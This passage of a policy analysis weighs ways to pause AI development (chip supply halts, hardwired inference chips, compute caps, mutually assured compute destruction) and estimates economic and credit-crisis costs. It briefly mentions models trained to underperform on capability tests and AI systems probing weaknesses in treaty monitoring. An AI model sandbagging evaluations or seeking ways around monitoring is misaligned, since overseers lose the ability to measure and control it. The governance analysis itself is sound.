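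The group proposes adjusting the percentages as it measures progress, and admits that a constant percentage gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak, when the time is less useful. Compute shares do little to prevent an overhang, and are attractive mainly because auditors can check them and companies could start following them soon.

### Stopping the supply of new chips

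A ban on new data centers would still let companies accumulate a lot of compute if chip production continued. They could replace the chips in existing buildings with better ones. By the figures given earlier, OpenAI got nearly twice as much compute per watt at the end of 2025 as it had two years before. Companies could also store new chips until the ban ended.

In *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026), Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, argues for targeting the chips. Krueger and 26 colleagues propose a "hardwired pause," in which chipmakers would switch from chips that can train AI to inference-only chips, which could only run approved models. These would gradually replace the chips already in data centers.

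One way to make such a chip is to build a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, into the circuits. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) proposes this kind of design to save energy. The company Taalas already makes hardwired chips. According to *AI baked into silicon*, Taalas can adapt its design to a new model in about two months because it has to change only two of roughly 100 metal layers. Customers could therefore get an updated model fairly quickly once regulators approved it, but they would have to buy new chips to run it.

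Hardwired chips would solve the main problem with an inference floor, because companies could keep adding chips to serve customers without adding to the stock they could later use for training.

Hardwired chips would be only a partial solution, because much of the work in AI research is inference. If an approved model were good enough to write research code or generate training data, more hardwired chips would still allow more automated AI research. The chips couldn't train the next model, but they could help developers train it on other chips. To prevent this, regulators would need to approve only models that were poor at AI research, or limit the number of chips that ran the better ones.

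A supply halt is practical because few companies can make the essential parts. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and that TSMC has no rival of similar scale in advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor. ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. These machines cost about $400 million each, and *AI breakout time* says that a sale of that size is much easier to trace than that of a $40,000 chip.

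Existing chips are harder to deal with. Krueger and his colleagues estimate that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of them. In an April 2026 post, *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, Krueger suggested that governments compensate the companies they shut down and pay people, perhaps well above the market price, to hand in chips missing from official records. If the pause ended before governments had collected or replaced these chips, developers could immediately return to large training runs. But they would have roughly as much compute as before the pause, so the jump in training compute would be small.

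Some people would go further and destroy the factories. One commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* guessed that rebuilding the supply chain and training cutting-edge models again would take 10 to 20 years, long enough to revive a failed agreement. A member of the project's team replied that destroying the factories might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about hidden projects. If most of the world had given up advanced chips, a hidden project with 100,000 of them might gain a decisive lead, whereas under Plan A it would be tiny compared with the legal AI industry. The commenter answered that most of the hidden chips would fail after about five years, and that their owners would lack the robots and factories needed to turn a clever model into military power.

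The main weakness of a supply halt is that algorithms would keep improving. If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* notes that better algorithms reduce the compute a model needs. At the rate given earlier, two years of improvement would make a frozen stock of chips as useful as one eight times as large, though a chip shortage would slow some of the research.

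### Should progress come from software or hardware?

A government that stopped new chips would still have to decide how much software progress to allow. Forethought leans toward a software-first plan, which would ban new compute and chip factories and let developers improve algorithms slowly. AI Futures Project's Plan A is hardware-first, so it would tightly limit algorithms while the stock of chips grew. Forethought isn't sure which plan is safer and suspects that AI Futures Project isn't sure either.

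The best reason to prefer hardware is that large models with readable reasoning may be safer than smaller, more efficient ones, which might reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that people can't read. Forethought regards this as a serious drawback of its software-first plan. But it argues that developers will eventually have to learn to make such models safe, and that under its plan they could do so with help from the readable models they already had.

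Forethought suggests three ways to keep hidden projects from benefiting from leaked algorithms: better security, algorithms that work only at large scale, and software that runs very inefficiently on anyone else's chips. Gundlach and colleagues' results make scale-dependent algorithms plausible, but nobody has shown that developers can choose to discover those and avoid discovering ones that also work at small scale.

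Software progress is also harder to predict. A Forethought reader pointed out that someone might invent a method that learns from far fewer examples and keeps learning while in use. Capability could then jump without any new chips.

Software progress may also be difficult to regulate. A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement imagined an Indian company publishing a harmless-looking paper about training data. Academics notice that the company's model seems subtly smarter. While the American regulator is still discussing this with its Indian counterpart, companies in Europe and the United States copy the method, and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over it. The commenter guessed that rules of this kind could slow software progress by at most a factor of two, and was more confident that governments could control physical objects such as chips.

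That objection applies to both plans, because Plan A also depends on holding algorithms back. If that failed, the damage would be smaller with a fixed stock of chips. If unapproved algorithms made training eight times as efficient, developers would have eight times the effective compute under a software-first plan, but under Plan A in 2033 that gain would come on top of a hundredfold increase in hardware. Another participant preferred to let algorithms advance and rely on heavy restrictions on compute, which might gain 15 to 30 years. Someone replied that this was one of about five plans that could compete with Plan A.

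Forethought argues for starting with software because that plan is easier to reverse. If nobody could make the more efficient models safe, governments could allow more chips, though building them would take a while. If governments started with hardware and later found that they couldn't monitor it well enough, they would have to destroy data centers and factories that had become enormously valuable. This argument is good but incomplete, because no government can take back an algorithm that has leaked. Starting with software is therefore easier to reverse only if security is good enough to keep the most dangerous discoveries from spreading.

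### Releasing the compute slowly

Governments could also let the stock of compute grow and raise the limits on its use in steps. Suppose the stock grows 30-fold during a pause, which would take three to four years at recent rates, while the legal limit on the size of a training run stays fixed. If the limit then tripled each year, developers would need just over three years to reach runs 30 times the old size, whereas without a cap they might get there within months.

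This calculation assumes that the stock stops growing when the pause ends. If companies keep adding chips, the cap takes much longer to catch up.

| Growth of the stock after the pause | Time until a cap that triples each year catches up |
|---|---|
| None | 3.1 years |
| 1.5 times a year | 4.9 years |
| 2 times a year | 8.4 years |
| 2.5 times a year | 18.7 years |
| 3 times a year | Never |

At recent growth rates, the legal limit would stay far below what the chips could support, either for decades or forever, and anyone who broke the rule could use the spare compute. Slow release therefore needs at least a partial limit on new chips to work as intended.

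A cap on training compute would also fail to prevent a backlog of algorithms from building up. By the upper estimate given earlier, that backlog could make the first run after a three-year pause about 23 times as effective, and even a much smaller one could produce a noticeable jump. The cap wouldn't restrict how many experiments developers ran or how many AI researchers they used, either.

Governments could cap capability itself. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a ceiling on capabilities that the United States and China would raise together, at the same rate. The ceiling would cover progress from any source, but it is harder to define than a limit in FLOP, such as the one in the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Companies could also train their models to do badly on capability tests.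 AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks, to see whether hidden ability appeared, and by having AI systems review the company's research.

Waiting too long to raise the ceiling is also risky, according to Astral Codex Ten. Arms agreements often fail, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Chips and algorithms would keep improving until people could train dangerous AI on the sort of hardware a university owns. Raising the ceiling gradually would let governments use the agreement while it still held.

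Slow release would work well after a pause that ended as planned, but its main weakness is that it requires an orderly end. A court that struck down the pause could strike down the cap as well, and a country that abandoned the agreement would have no reason to honor the schedule. The overhang objection is mostly about unplanned endings like these.

Controls built into chips might keep a cap in force for longer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes chips that need a regular licence signal, which an authority could withhold if someone moved the chips to a prohibited location. According to the paper, limiting the connections between chips is a less promising way to prevent large training runs. Nobody makes chips with such limits built in, and developers are getting better at training over slow connections. Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across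 continents at ordinary internet speeds.

### Putting new compute within a rival's reach

Plan A accepts a huge buildup of compute and tries to make it reversible. It accepts the buildup partly because of the advantages of hardware over software, and partly so that developers have enough compute to use safer methods. AI Futures Project gives the example of companies agreeing to use algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient. They would need ten times the compute to reach the same capability, or a little over two years of growth at recent rates. But if the deal collapsed, a developer could switch back to the old algorithm and become ten times more efficient almost at once.

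One proposal for dealing with the buildup is mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its new data centers in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put nearly all of its own in Canada. Each country's chips would work only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from the other country. If either country broke the deal, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy the violator's data centers.

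AI Futures Project expects this to be less violent than it sounds. A country couldn't easily defend data centers so far from home, so it would have a strong reason to destroy them as it left so that its rival couldn't seize them. Each country would also keep a protected reserve of older chips, about as large as its stock before the deal. By Forethought's figures for compute growth, the reserves would amount to about 1% of the world's compute in 2033 and 0.01% in 2040. Destroying the rest would return the world's compute to roughly its 2030 level, and a takeoff would lose most of the extra speed that the buildup made possible.

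Forethought doubts that the threat would work. It estimates that a takeoff in 2033 might last only about two weeks, so a delay of several days in detecting a violation could be too long. A country that broke the deal could copy its new models and algorithms elsewhere before it lost the data centers, then rebuild with a large head start. It might also have millions of expert-level AI systems looking for weaknesses in the monitoring. Forethought suggests that AI systems everywhere should refuse to help with such searches, but this would hinder the people strengthening the monitoring, who also need to find its weaknesses.

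Enforcement would also have to be fast, because the offending country might send troops to defend its data centers or might already have found a way around the "continue" messages. Banning its troops from the area near the sites would help. The arrangement becomes more complicated when other countries catch up. If some of Europe's data centers were within American reach and the rest within Chinese reach, the United States would have to trust China to destroy the ones within Chinese reach. China and Europe could also break the deal together, and the United States couldn't stop them on its own.

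Forethought worries most that a country might not be willing to destroy the other's data centers, even after the other broke the deal. Under nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because an attack would bring retaliation. The same logic would protect a country that broke the deal. If the United States broke it, China would know that destroying American data centers meant losing its own. To prevent a quick recovery, the two countries would also have to destroy each other's chip factories and robots, which by then could be most of the physical economy.

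China might end up weaker by carrying out its threat. Under Plan A, it would have a little over half as much compute as the United States in 2040, but only a tenth as much in the protected reserves. Plan A treats a return to the old balance as reassuring because neither side would gain a new advantage. But that return would be a heavy loss for China, and the United States could already have copied the results of China's secret work. China and every later government that inherited the deal would have to believe that an AI takeover was the greater danger.

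As a possible fix, Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a mistake could then destroy much of the economy before anyone could check. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* raises a similar concern about false alarms even when people are in charge. Nuclear powers can hide some of their weapons and wait, but a nervous country might be tempted to strike or seize exposed data centers first.

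In a critique of AI Futures Project's plan, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argues that experts might disagree about whether a country had violated an AI agreement, whereas radar can show that a country has launched missiles. The plan also doesn't explain how governments would settle ordinary disagreements before one of them used the switch. And a country could use the switch for reasons unrelated to AI safety, for instance if its economy depended less on chips than its rival's did.

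Davidson raised the overhang on a draft before publication, and *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* calls his criticism constructive. Plan A also lacks rules for settling disputes. A member of its team told 1a3orn that they had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. He argued that public research and the threat of destruction would still be a large improvement on today's race, even if governments had to muddle through each dispute. That may be true while the threat is believable, but it doesn't answer Forethought's objection about willingness, which matters most after somebody has broken the deal.

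None of these measures is essential for a short pause by one country. AI Futures Project itself considers mutual destruction less important in that case. In a one-year pause, the stock of compute would grow by a factor of 2.5 to 3 at recent rates, compared with a factor of 100 in the first three years of Plan A.

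## What would a pause cost once the data centers are built?

The cost of a pause depends mostly on what happens to the chips. Switching off every AI data center for a year would remove computing capacity worth roughly $600 billion at recent prices. If a pause stopped only research, companies could use their research chips to serve customers, who might get better service than before for about a year. The main drawback would be a longer wait for better models.

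### Money that is already gone

The cost of a pause is the difference between what happens with a pause and what would have happened without one. If a company has already spent $44 billion on a data center and cannot get it back, that money is a sunk cost, not a cost of the pause. The costs of the pause include the services that idle chips would have provided and the income that canceled projects would have earned, minus the money and labor saved by canceling them.

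Idle chips also lose value. *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* (Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff, 2026) describes how each new generation of equipment is much cheaper and more powerful than the last, so a chip switched back on after two idle years would compete with far better ones. A chip is worth what its owner can earn from it, so adding this fall in value to the lost services would count the same loss twice.

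Shutting down a finished data center for a year appears to cost about four times as much as opening it a year late. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), models a 100-megawatt site over its working life. Opening the site a year late costs about $550 million, or 5.5% of its value. The loss is fairly small because the company also buys the chips a year later. At full capacity, the site earns nearly $200 million a month, so a year's shutdown would lose about $2.4 billion. The comparison is rough because the figure for the delay is after tax and the figure for the shutdown isn't.

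Contracts for future spending are harder to classify as spent or avoidable. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Google's parent company, Alphabet, had $924 billion in purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, and another $152 billion in obligations such as leases that hadn't started. Five large companies together have promised more than $3 trillion for data centers, leases and energy, according to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). A company that can't get out of a contract may treat the money as already spent. For society, much of that spending is still avoidable, because the workers and materials needed for chips that haven't been made can go to something else.

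### Losses and transfers

If Alphabet canceled an order and paid the supplier a fee, the fee would be a transfer: the supplier would gain exactly what Alphabet lost, and society as a whole would be no poorer. A fall in the price of renting chips is also a transfer, from cloud companies to their customers. Lost services, however, would make society poorer, because nobody receives them.

A company's share price might fall because the company will provide fewer services or because it will have to charge less for them, and only the first is a loss to society. Share prices can also move a long way without any change in output. The data centers were running as usual on October 30, 2026, but *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value that day, partly because investors were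 worried about AI spending.

But investors' losses can lead to real ones, because people who feel poorer spend less. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) estimates that if household wealth stayed flat in 2026 instead of growing, GDP growth would be about two thirds of a percentage point lower. A fall of around 7% in the S&P 500 between June and December would be enough to keep wealth flat. If businesses then laid off workers who couldn't find other jobs, society would lose what those workers would have produced, and unpaid debts could make the damage worse.

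### How much companies are spending

In June 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues expected the largest US technology companies to spend about $670 billion on AI infrastructure that year, or 2% of US GDP. By late October, according to Fitzgerald, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were planning $720 billion to $740 billion in capital expenditure, or up to about 2.2% of the same GDP. They spent $210 billion of it in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez's total, which includes SpaceX, is as much as $828 billion, or about 2.5%. Several banks expect spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027.

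IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (December 2025) put the AI share of the largest companies' spending at roughly 75%. At that share, the four companies' AI spending would be about $550 billion, or 1.6% of GDP.

Economists disagree about how much AI spending adds to US growth. Federal Reserve Board economists estimate that it contributed 0.73 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026, about a third of that quarter's 2.1% annualized growth, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). The contribution would have been larger if companies had imported less equipment, since GDP counts only domestic production. Net imports of computers and parts subtracted 0.45 points.

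Estimates of AI investment's contribution to growth in 2025 are even further apart. Gizmodo reports that Goldman Sachs's chief economist put it at "basically zero." Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attributed 39% of third-quarter growth to AI investment. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, attributed 92% of growth in the first half of the year to investment in information processing equipment and software, a wider category.

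The boom continued into late 2026. The U.S. economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). An earlier estimate put growth at 3.4% and showed investment in information processing equipment rising at a 37.4% rate (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*).

None of these figures measures the cost of stopping. If companies canceled all new AI data centers, GDP would fall at first, but by less than the canceled spending, because much of the equipment is imported. Over time, other industries could use the workers and materials. Baker (2026) argues in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that AI construction is already crowding out other investment. Businesses in several parts of the country can't find construction workers, and spending on structures other than data centers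 has fallen since the start of 2025.

The workers would still have to find those jobs. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Home building could employ some of these people, but housing investment has fallen in six of the last seven quarters, partly because of high mortgage rates. A supply halt would threaten most of the data center jobs, but a research halt that let companies keep building wouldn't directly threaten them.

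### One gigawatt for one year

A site with one gigawatt of server power can serve as an example for comparing the kinds of pause. Epoch AI estimates that such a site typically costs $44 billion to build, including $30 billion for chips and other computing hardware. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports other estimates, ranging from about $35 billion (Bernstein, a broker) to $50–60 billion (Nvidia).

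Depreciation spreads that cost over the life of the equipment. Hardware depreciation is $7.5 billion a year if the hardware lasts four years, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume, or $5 billion if it lasts six, as Google assumes for its servers. The other $14 billion adds $0.7 billion a year if depreciated over 20 years, which is within the range of seven to 40 years that Google uses for its data centers. Interest at 6%, the cost of capital in the Carnegie model, is about $2.6 billion in the first year.

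Power costs surprisingly little by comparison. Epoch AI's cost model assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, average use of 71% of capacity, and another 14% for cooling and other overhead:

1,000,000 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 ≈ $0.6 billion a year

Revenue is the least certain number. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that renting an Nvidia GB200 chip costs $10 an hour, which would bring in about $24 billion a year for one gigawatt. Large customers with long contracts pay less, so the table uses about $13 billion per gigawatt, which is OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion divided by its average capacity.

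The table assumes one company owns the site and uses half of it for research and training, as OpenAI did with its compute in 2025. Figures are in billions of dollars a year and exclude staff, maintenance and taxes.

| | Before the pause | Research and training chips move to customers | Research and training chips stand idle | Whole site shuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from customers | 6.5 | 13.0 | 6.5 | 0 |
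| Power | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Interest | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Depreciation if hardware lasts four years | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Depreciation if hardware lasts six years | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Profit or loss, four-year life | −4.9 | 1.6 | −4.6 | −10.8 |
| Profit or loss, six-year life | −2.4 | 4.1 | −2.1 | −8.3 |

Depreciation and interest are the same in every case, so they don't affect which kind of pause is cheapest. The owner still has to cover them from whatever revenue is left.

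Idling the research chips would cost about $6.2 billion, which is the $6.5 billion customers would have paid to use them less $0.3 billion saved on power. The owner's accounts would show almost none of this loss, because the chips weren't earning revenue before the pause either. Shutting the whole site would cost about $12.4 billion, which is $13 billion worth of computing less $0.6 billion saved on power. At the $24 billion price, both losses would be almost twice as large.

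Renting the chips to customers also has a cost, because the company gives up the research it would have done with them. Companies could already rent these chips out, so they presumably expect the research to be worth at least as much as the rent. But some of that value comes from getting ahead of rivals, and if every company stopped at once, none would fall behind.

### Could customers use the freed chips?

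The table assumes customers would rent the extra capacity at the old price. S&P Global (2026) found in March that demand for AI capacity, from customers and from cloud companies' own products, still exceeded supply. The 30% rise in chip rental prices by May also suggests unmet demand. Tom's Hardware reports that Google Cloud's backlog of signed contracts roughly doubled in one quarter, to $460 billion. In October, Microsoft cut its planned spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

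However, some of that demand would disappear in a pause, because AI developers are among the largest cloud customers and order part of their computing capacity for research. A backlog that includes their contracts therefore overstates how much other customers would rent.

How much computing capacity a pause would free depends on what it stops. If OpenAI's final training runs still use about a twentieth of its compute, stopping only those runs would increase its capacity for serving customers by about a tenth. At recent growth rates, the industry's capacity grows by that proportion in little more than a month. Stopping all research and training would double OpenAI's capacity for serving customers, which equals about eight or nine months of growth. Customers could probably absorb the first increase easily, but the second would be harder to absorb if it came all at once while new chips were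 still arriving.

If every developer doubled its customer capacity at the same time, prices would have to fall. How far they fell would depend on elasticity, the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%. The table shows the effect on the one-gigawatt site, which earned $6.5 billion from customers before the pause.

| Elasticity of demand | Change in price | Revenue after the pause begins |
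|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −75% | $3.3 billion |
| 1 | −50% | $6.5 billion |
| 2 | −29% | $9.2 billion |

Even in the first row, customers get twice as much computing as before. The owner's revenue falls by half, but that is a transfer to customers, who pay less.

The chips might also be busy less of the time. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that training keeps a new data center almost fully occupied, and that use drops below 70% when the site switches to inference. They take 70% as the average. Some capacity would therefore go unused even if there were enough customers overall.

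### If models stop improving

Demand might keep growing for a year or two as more businesses adopt existing models, but it could then level off because some uses need better models. A data center's value is sensitive to demand. In the Carnegie model, a 5% rise in long-run revenue increases the site's value by about 8.5%, so a 5% fall would presumably reduce it by a similar amount.

Better software could also reduce the number of chips that customers need. Meta expects to make its Muse model, which is very expensive to run, more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If engineers could do that during a pause, usage would have to grow tenfold to keep the same chips busy. Cheaper models usually attract more use, but not necessarily ten times as much.

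The cost of a pause to data center owners also depends on whether chip production continues. If factories kept producing better chips, the rent on old ones would keep falling. A pause that stopped production would leave only the installed chips available, so their owners could charge customers more, and existing data centers might become more valuable.

### Estimates of the total cost

Published estimates of the cost of a pause are scarce, but OpenAI's cloud bill gives a rough starting point. In 2025 the company paid about $15,500 per H100-equivalent, based on the average number it had during the year. At that price, the 40 million H100-equivalents projected to be running at the end of 2026 would rent for about $620 billion a year, which is the source of the $600 billion figure for a full shutdown. That figure includes chips that rank posts and ads, but excludes the cost of any recession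 and the value of lost progress.

If the five best-supplied developers left their research chips idle, the value of the idle chips would be much smaller, at most about $150 billion a year. This estimate is based on their likely share in late 2025, which was less than half of the world's AI compute, with perhaps half of that used for research.

Gan estimates the cost to customers in a different way, by comparing the services they receive with and without a pause:

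value of services per month = √(quality of the model × compute serving customers)

Value to customers grows with the square root of compute, so they need four times as much compute to get twice the value. Quality rises tenfold during takeoff. Total compute doubles every six months with or without a pause, and 45% of it normally serves customers.

In Gan's main policies, a developer uses all its chips for safety research for several months, then resumes progress at the original pace. The total delay is at most a year. The table's probability of catastrophe assumes that safety research is as productive as in Gan's main scenario, where the probability of catastrophe would be 75% at full speed.

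| Policy | Services lost over two years | Services lost over five years | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40% of compute for safety | 52% | 4.1% | 8% |
| 12 months of safety research, then 5% of compute for safety | 51% | 4.7% | 9% |
| 12 months of safety research, then all spare compute for safety | 100% | 13% | 2% |

In the last row, customers get no services for 30 months. The five-year loss is still only 13% because services grow so quickly that the early years add little to the total. At full speed, five years of services are worth 13.65 times as much as two years. If a pause made companies invest less, or if demand grew more slowly, the percentage losses would be higher.

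Gan doesn't estimate how much value customers would lose in a pause in which every chip serves them, but the formula can be used to calculate it. Raising the share of compute that serves customers from 45% to 100% would immediately make services about 50% more valuable. With development at full speed, better models would take about 13 months to make up that difference, so customers would be better off throughout a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff. They would be worse off for the next 11 months, until the paused developer finished its own takeoff. They would lose about a quarter of the total value over two years and 2% over five.

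That takes less from customers than any policy in the table, but it also does much less for safety, because most of what Gan's policies take from customers goes to safety research.

The commenter on *AI 2040* who proposed destroying the chip factories gave a less formal estimate. They expected a huge stock market crash and expensive compensation for the companies, but not huge effects outside the AI industry. That seems too optimistic, because many other businesses now rely on these data centers, and consumers would spend less as their wealth fell, which would affect people who have nothing to do with AI.

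### Costs beside benefits

Gan reports lost services and the risk of catastrophe separately, without converting one into the other. To illustrate a simple conversion, suppose a year-long full shutdown costs $620 billion and lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one percentage point. With about eight billion people alive, that saves 80 million lives on average, at less than $8,000 each. Someone who believed in that reduction would probably consider the shutdown cheap even if it cost several times more.

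Someone who doubts that a pause would reduce the risk would consider the $620 billion wasted. If safe superintelligence could prevent most of the world's 60 million annual deaths, a year's delay might also lead to nearly as many deaths as the shutdown prevented. The comparison therefore depends much more on how far a pause lowers the risk, and on how soon advanced AI would save lives, than on the price of idle data centers.

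## Could a pause set off a credit crisis?

A pause could set off a credit crisis if companies that borrowed to build data centers lost so much income that they defaulted, and if their lenders then stopped lending to sound businesses too. A full shutdown could plausibly do that. A research halt that let companies keep serving customers probably wouldn't, though some heavily indebted cloud companies would be in trouble. So far investors have faced only talk of a slowdown and votes against new data centers. Share prices fell both times, but the losses didn't spread far into other markets.

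### Where the money comes from

Until recently, hyperscalers paid for most of their data centers with their own cash. But in December 2025 the Bank of England expected outside investors, mostly lenders, to finance about half of the $5 trillion in AI spending over the next five years, The Edge Singapore reported. Some of the richest companies now spend more than they take in. *$2.5T has been wiped from US stocks* (Dziurko, 2026) puts Alphabet's free cash flow at minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and Amazon's at minus $42.4 billion over 12 months.

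Bonds fill much of the gap. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers' AI-related bond sales to more than double in 2026, to over $305 billion, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds sold by investment-grade companies, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default. BofA expects the five largest hyperscalers' capital expenditure to total about $795 billion in 2026, according to Reuters' *Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (2026). Bonds could therefore cover a little over a third of that spending.

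Neoclouds, the smaller companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, have weaker credit. They often use the chips as collateral to borrow from private credit funds, which lend investors' money outside the banking system. CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, borrowed $2.3 billion against its Nvidia chips in 2023.

Other data centers belong to special-purpose companies, which exist only to own one project and borrow against it. Meta set one up for its Hyperion campus in Louisiana. Under the deal it announced in October 2025, funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%, and the two share development costs of about $27 billion. Blue Owl's funds raised part of their share by selling debt to Pimco and other bond investors. Meta rents the campus for an initial four years and can extend the lease. If it leaves during the first 16 years, it may have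 to compensate the venture for a fall in the campus's value.

Hyperion's lenders rely mainly on Meta, which has a large advertising business. Where the tenant is an AI developer, lenders depend on a company that still needs investors' money to pay its rent. Some of those investors also supply the developer's compute. Google, for example, invests in Anthropic and sells it compute, so if a pause hurt Anthropic, Google could lose both a customer and part of its investment.

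The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area is increasingly likely to spread to another. The Bank puts the hyperscalers' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) says this figure includes existing debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees. Much of it is payment for things the companies haven't received yet, so it is not a forecast of losses.

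### From a pause to a default

A pause would first lower AI developers' expected revenue. A developer whose models had stopped improving would expect fewer new customers and might need less compute, so it would cut its commitments where it could. For example, Anthropic could end its deals with SpaceX on short notice. Longer contracts are harder to leave, but a landlord can't collect rent from a developer that has run out of money.

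The effect on a borrower depends on how much debt it has. Suppose a neocloud builds the one-gigawatt site described earlier for $44 billion and borrows three quarters of the cost, $33 billion, at 8% interest. It repays the loan in equal installments over six years, which comes to $7.1 billion a year. A developer rents the whole site for $13 billion a year and power costs $0.6 billion, leaving the neocloud $12.4 billion. Suppose the loan terms also require this income to stay at least 1.3 times the loan payments, or $9.3 billion a year.

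The first three falls in rent below come from the earlier calculation for a research halt in which every developer doubled its customer capacity at once. Figures are in billions of dollars a year and leave out staff, maintenance and taxes.

| Change in rent | Rent | Left after power | Can the owner pay its lenders $7.1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 12.4 | Yes |
| −29% | 9.2 | 8.6 | Yes, but it breaches the loan terms |
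| −50% | 6.5 | 5.9 | No, it is 1.2 short |
| −75% | 3.3 | 2.7 | No, it is 4.5 short |
| −100% (full shutdown) | 0 | 0 | No, it is 7.1 short |

The owner breaches its loan terms once rent falls by about a quarter, and it runs short of cash once the fall reaches about 40%. A breach doesn't have to end in default, because the lender can charge a higher rate or agree to wait instead of demanding early repayment. Waiting would make sense if the pause had a fixed end date. A fall in market rents affects the owner only when the lease ends or the tenant gets out of it.

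If the lenders seize the site, their loss depends on what the chips and buildings are worth. After two years, the neocloud still owes $23.6 billion. If chips last four years and buildings last 20, the site would normally be worth about $27.6 billion at that point, enough to repay the loan. If the pause halved that value, the lenders would lose nearly $10 billion, or about two fifths of the debt. A fall of that size is plausible because many owners might be selling at once to few buyers.

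Those lenders include insurers, pension funds and private credit funds. Suppose an insurer has $10 of its own capital for every $100 of assets. If AI loans make up 5% of its assets and lose two fifths of their value, the insurer loses a fifth of its capital and survives. If they make up 25%, the same rate of loss takes all of its capital. The danger therefore comes from lenders with a large share of their assets in AI loans, and outsiders have trouble identifying them when a loan passes through several funds and special-purpose companies.

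The last step would be a cut in lending to businesses unrelated to AI. Hedge funds could speed this up. The Bank of England warns that during severe financial stress, funds that trade with a lot of borrowed money could amplify price falls and pass losses back to the banks that finance them.

### Where each kind of pause would hit

| Kind of pause | First financial effect | Most exposed |
|---|---|---|
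| Training cap | Developers may order less new capacity; existing rents change little | Neoclouds that need new contracts |
| Research halt | Rents fall as research chips move to customers, or developers pay for idle chips | Neoclouds with short leases; developers with long ones |
| Compute-share limit | Similar, but more gradual if regulators phase it in | The same companies |
| Supply halt | Orders for chips and buildings stop | Chipmakers, builders and lenders to unfinished sites |
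| Full shutdown | Rent and customer revenue stop almost at once | Every borrower whose main income comes from AI |

A supply halt would hurt some borrowers and help others. An unfinished data center without chips earns nothing, so its lenders could lose most of their money. Finished ones might rise in value because chips would be scarcer. Hyperscalers, among the largest borrowers, would also stop spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year. In *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026), D.A. Davidson analyst Gil Luria said that if progress slowed, the hyperscalers could stop building and "just digest what they have." He compared this with Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic, which made its cash flow surge.

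Luria's argument is weaker for the first year or two of a pause, because hyperscalers have already committed to buying a great deal of equipment. They would have to keep paying unless suppliers or a legal ban released them from their contracts. In that case, the suppliers and their lenders would bear the loss.

A full shutdown is much more dangerous because it would hit almost every AI borrower at the same time. Meta and Google could keep paying their debts from advertising revenue, but neoclouds and developers that sell only AI would have almost no income. A shutdown of a month or two might be manageable if lenders agreed to wait. After a year, many of these companies would probably have failed without public support.

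### What happened after the call to slow down

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and other AI leaders soon backed him. A lot of money depended on the expectation that development would not slow. Optimism about AI had been the main driver of stock market gains over the previous year, according to AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026).

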